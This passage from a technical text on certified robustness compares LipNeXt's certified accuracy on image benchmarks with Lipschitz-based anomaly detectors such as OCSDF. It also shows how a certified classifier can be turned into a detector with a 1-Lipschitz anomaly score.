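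Training updates the orthogonal matrices using the first few terms of the series for the matrix exponential, which is accurate because each step is small. After every pass through the data, the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors. This let the researchers train networks of up to 2 billion parameters. The researchers used a low-precision number format, and Brau and colleagues caution that the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

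The table gives LipNeXt's accuracy in per cent, with Euclidean radii. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories and Tiny-ImageNet has 200.

| Dataset | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, with generated images | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
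| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

A separate ImageNet model, trained for a radius of 1, certified 22.4% of images at that radius, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. Training for the larger radius greatly reduced its clean accuracy, to 41.0%.

These figures are not directly comparable with OCSDF's certified AUROC of 38.4% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. Chance is 10% for a classifier with ten classes and 50% for AUROC, and the classifier learns from labelled images of all ten classes. But any such classifier can be turned into a detector. Let F_k(x) be its output for class k, let y be the normal class, and let L_k be a bound on the Lipschitz constant of F_k − F_y. Then the anomaly score

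s(x) = max over k ≠ y of (F_k(x) − F_y(x))/L_k

is 1-Lipschitz, because each term is. If the classifier certifies a normal image at radius ε with the correct class, the image's score is at most −ε. If it certifies an anomaly with the correct class, the score is at least ε. The two scores are then at least 2ε apart, which is the gap that certified AUROC requires.

LipNeXt certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 36/255, so both images in a random pair are certified about 0.817² ≈ 67% of the time. Detectors built from this classifier would have a mean certified AUROC of about 67% or more, compared with OCSDF's 38.4%. They would not be one-class detectors, because the classifier was trained on the classes they treat as anomalies. LipNeXt is also newer and much larger, and it was trained with generated images. Still, the calculation shows that neither the Lipschitz constraint nor Euclidean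 distance forces certified AUROC on these images as low as OCSDF's. Training without the anomaly classes probably accounts for much of the difference.

Deep SVDD, an unconstrained one-class detector, has a clean AUROC of 64.8% on CIFAR-10, 7.4 points above OCSDF. Deep SVDD dates from 2018, so the comparison probably understates the gap between OCSDF and current unconstrained detectors.

On MVTec AD, the autoencoders of Bauer and Müller (2025) and Bauer (2026) both reach a clean AUROC of 99.9%. The published tests of OCSDF, DIFFINT and Wickes's Lipschitz detectors do not include this dataset, so they provide no certified figure for comparison. The anomalies in one-class CIFAR-10 are photographs of entirely different objects, whereas those in MVTec AD include small defects on otherwise normal products. The limit on summed radii would therefore keep many certificates on MVTec AD small, even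 for a detector with perfect clean accuracy.
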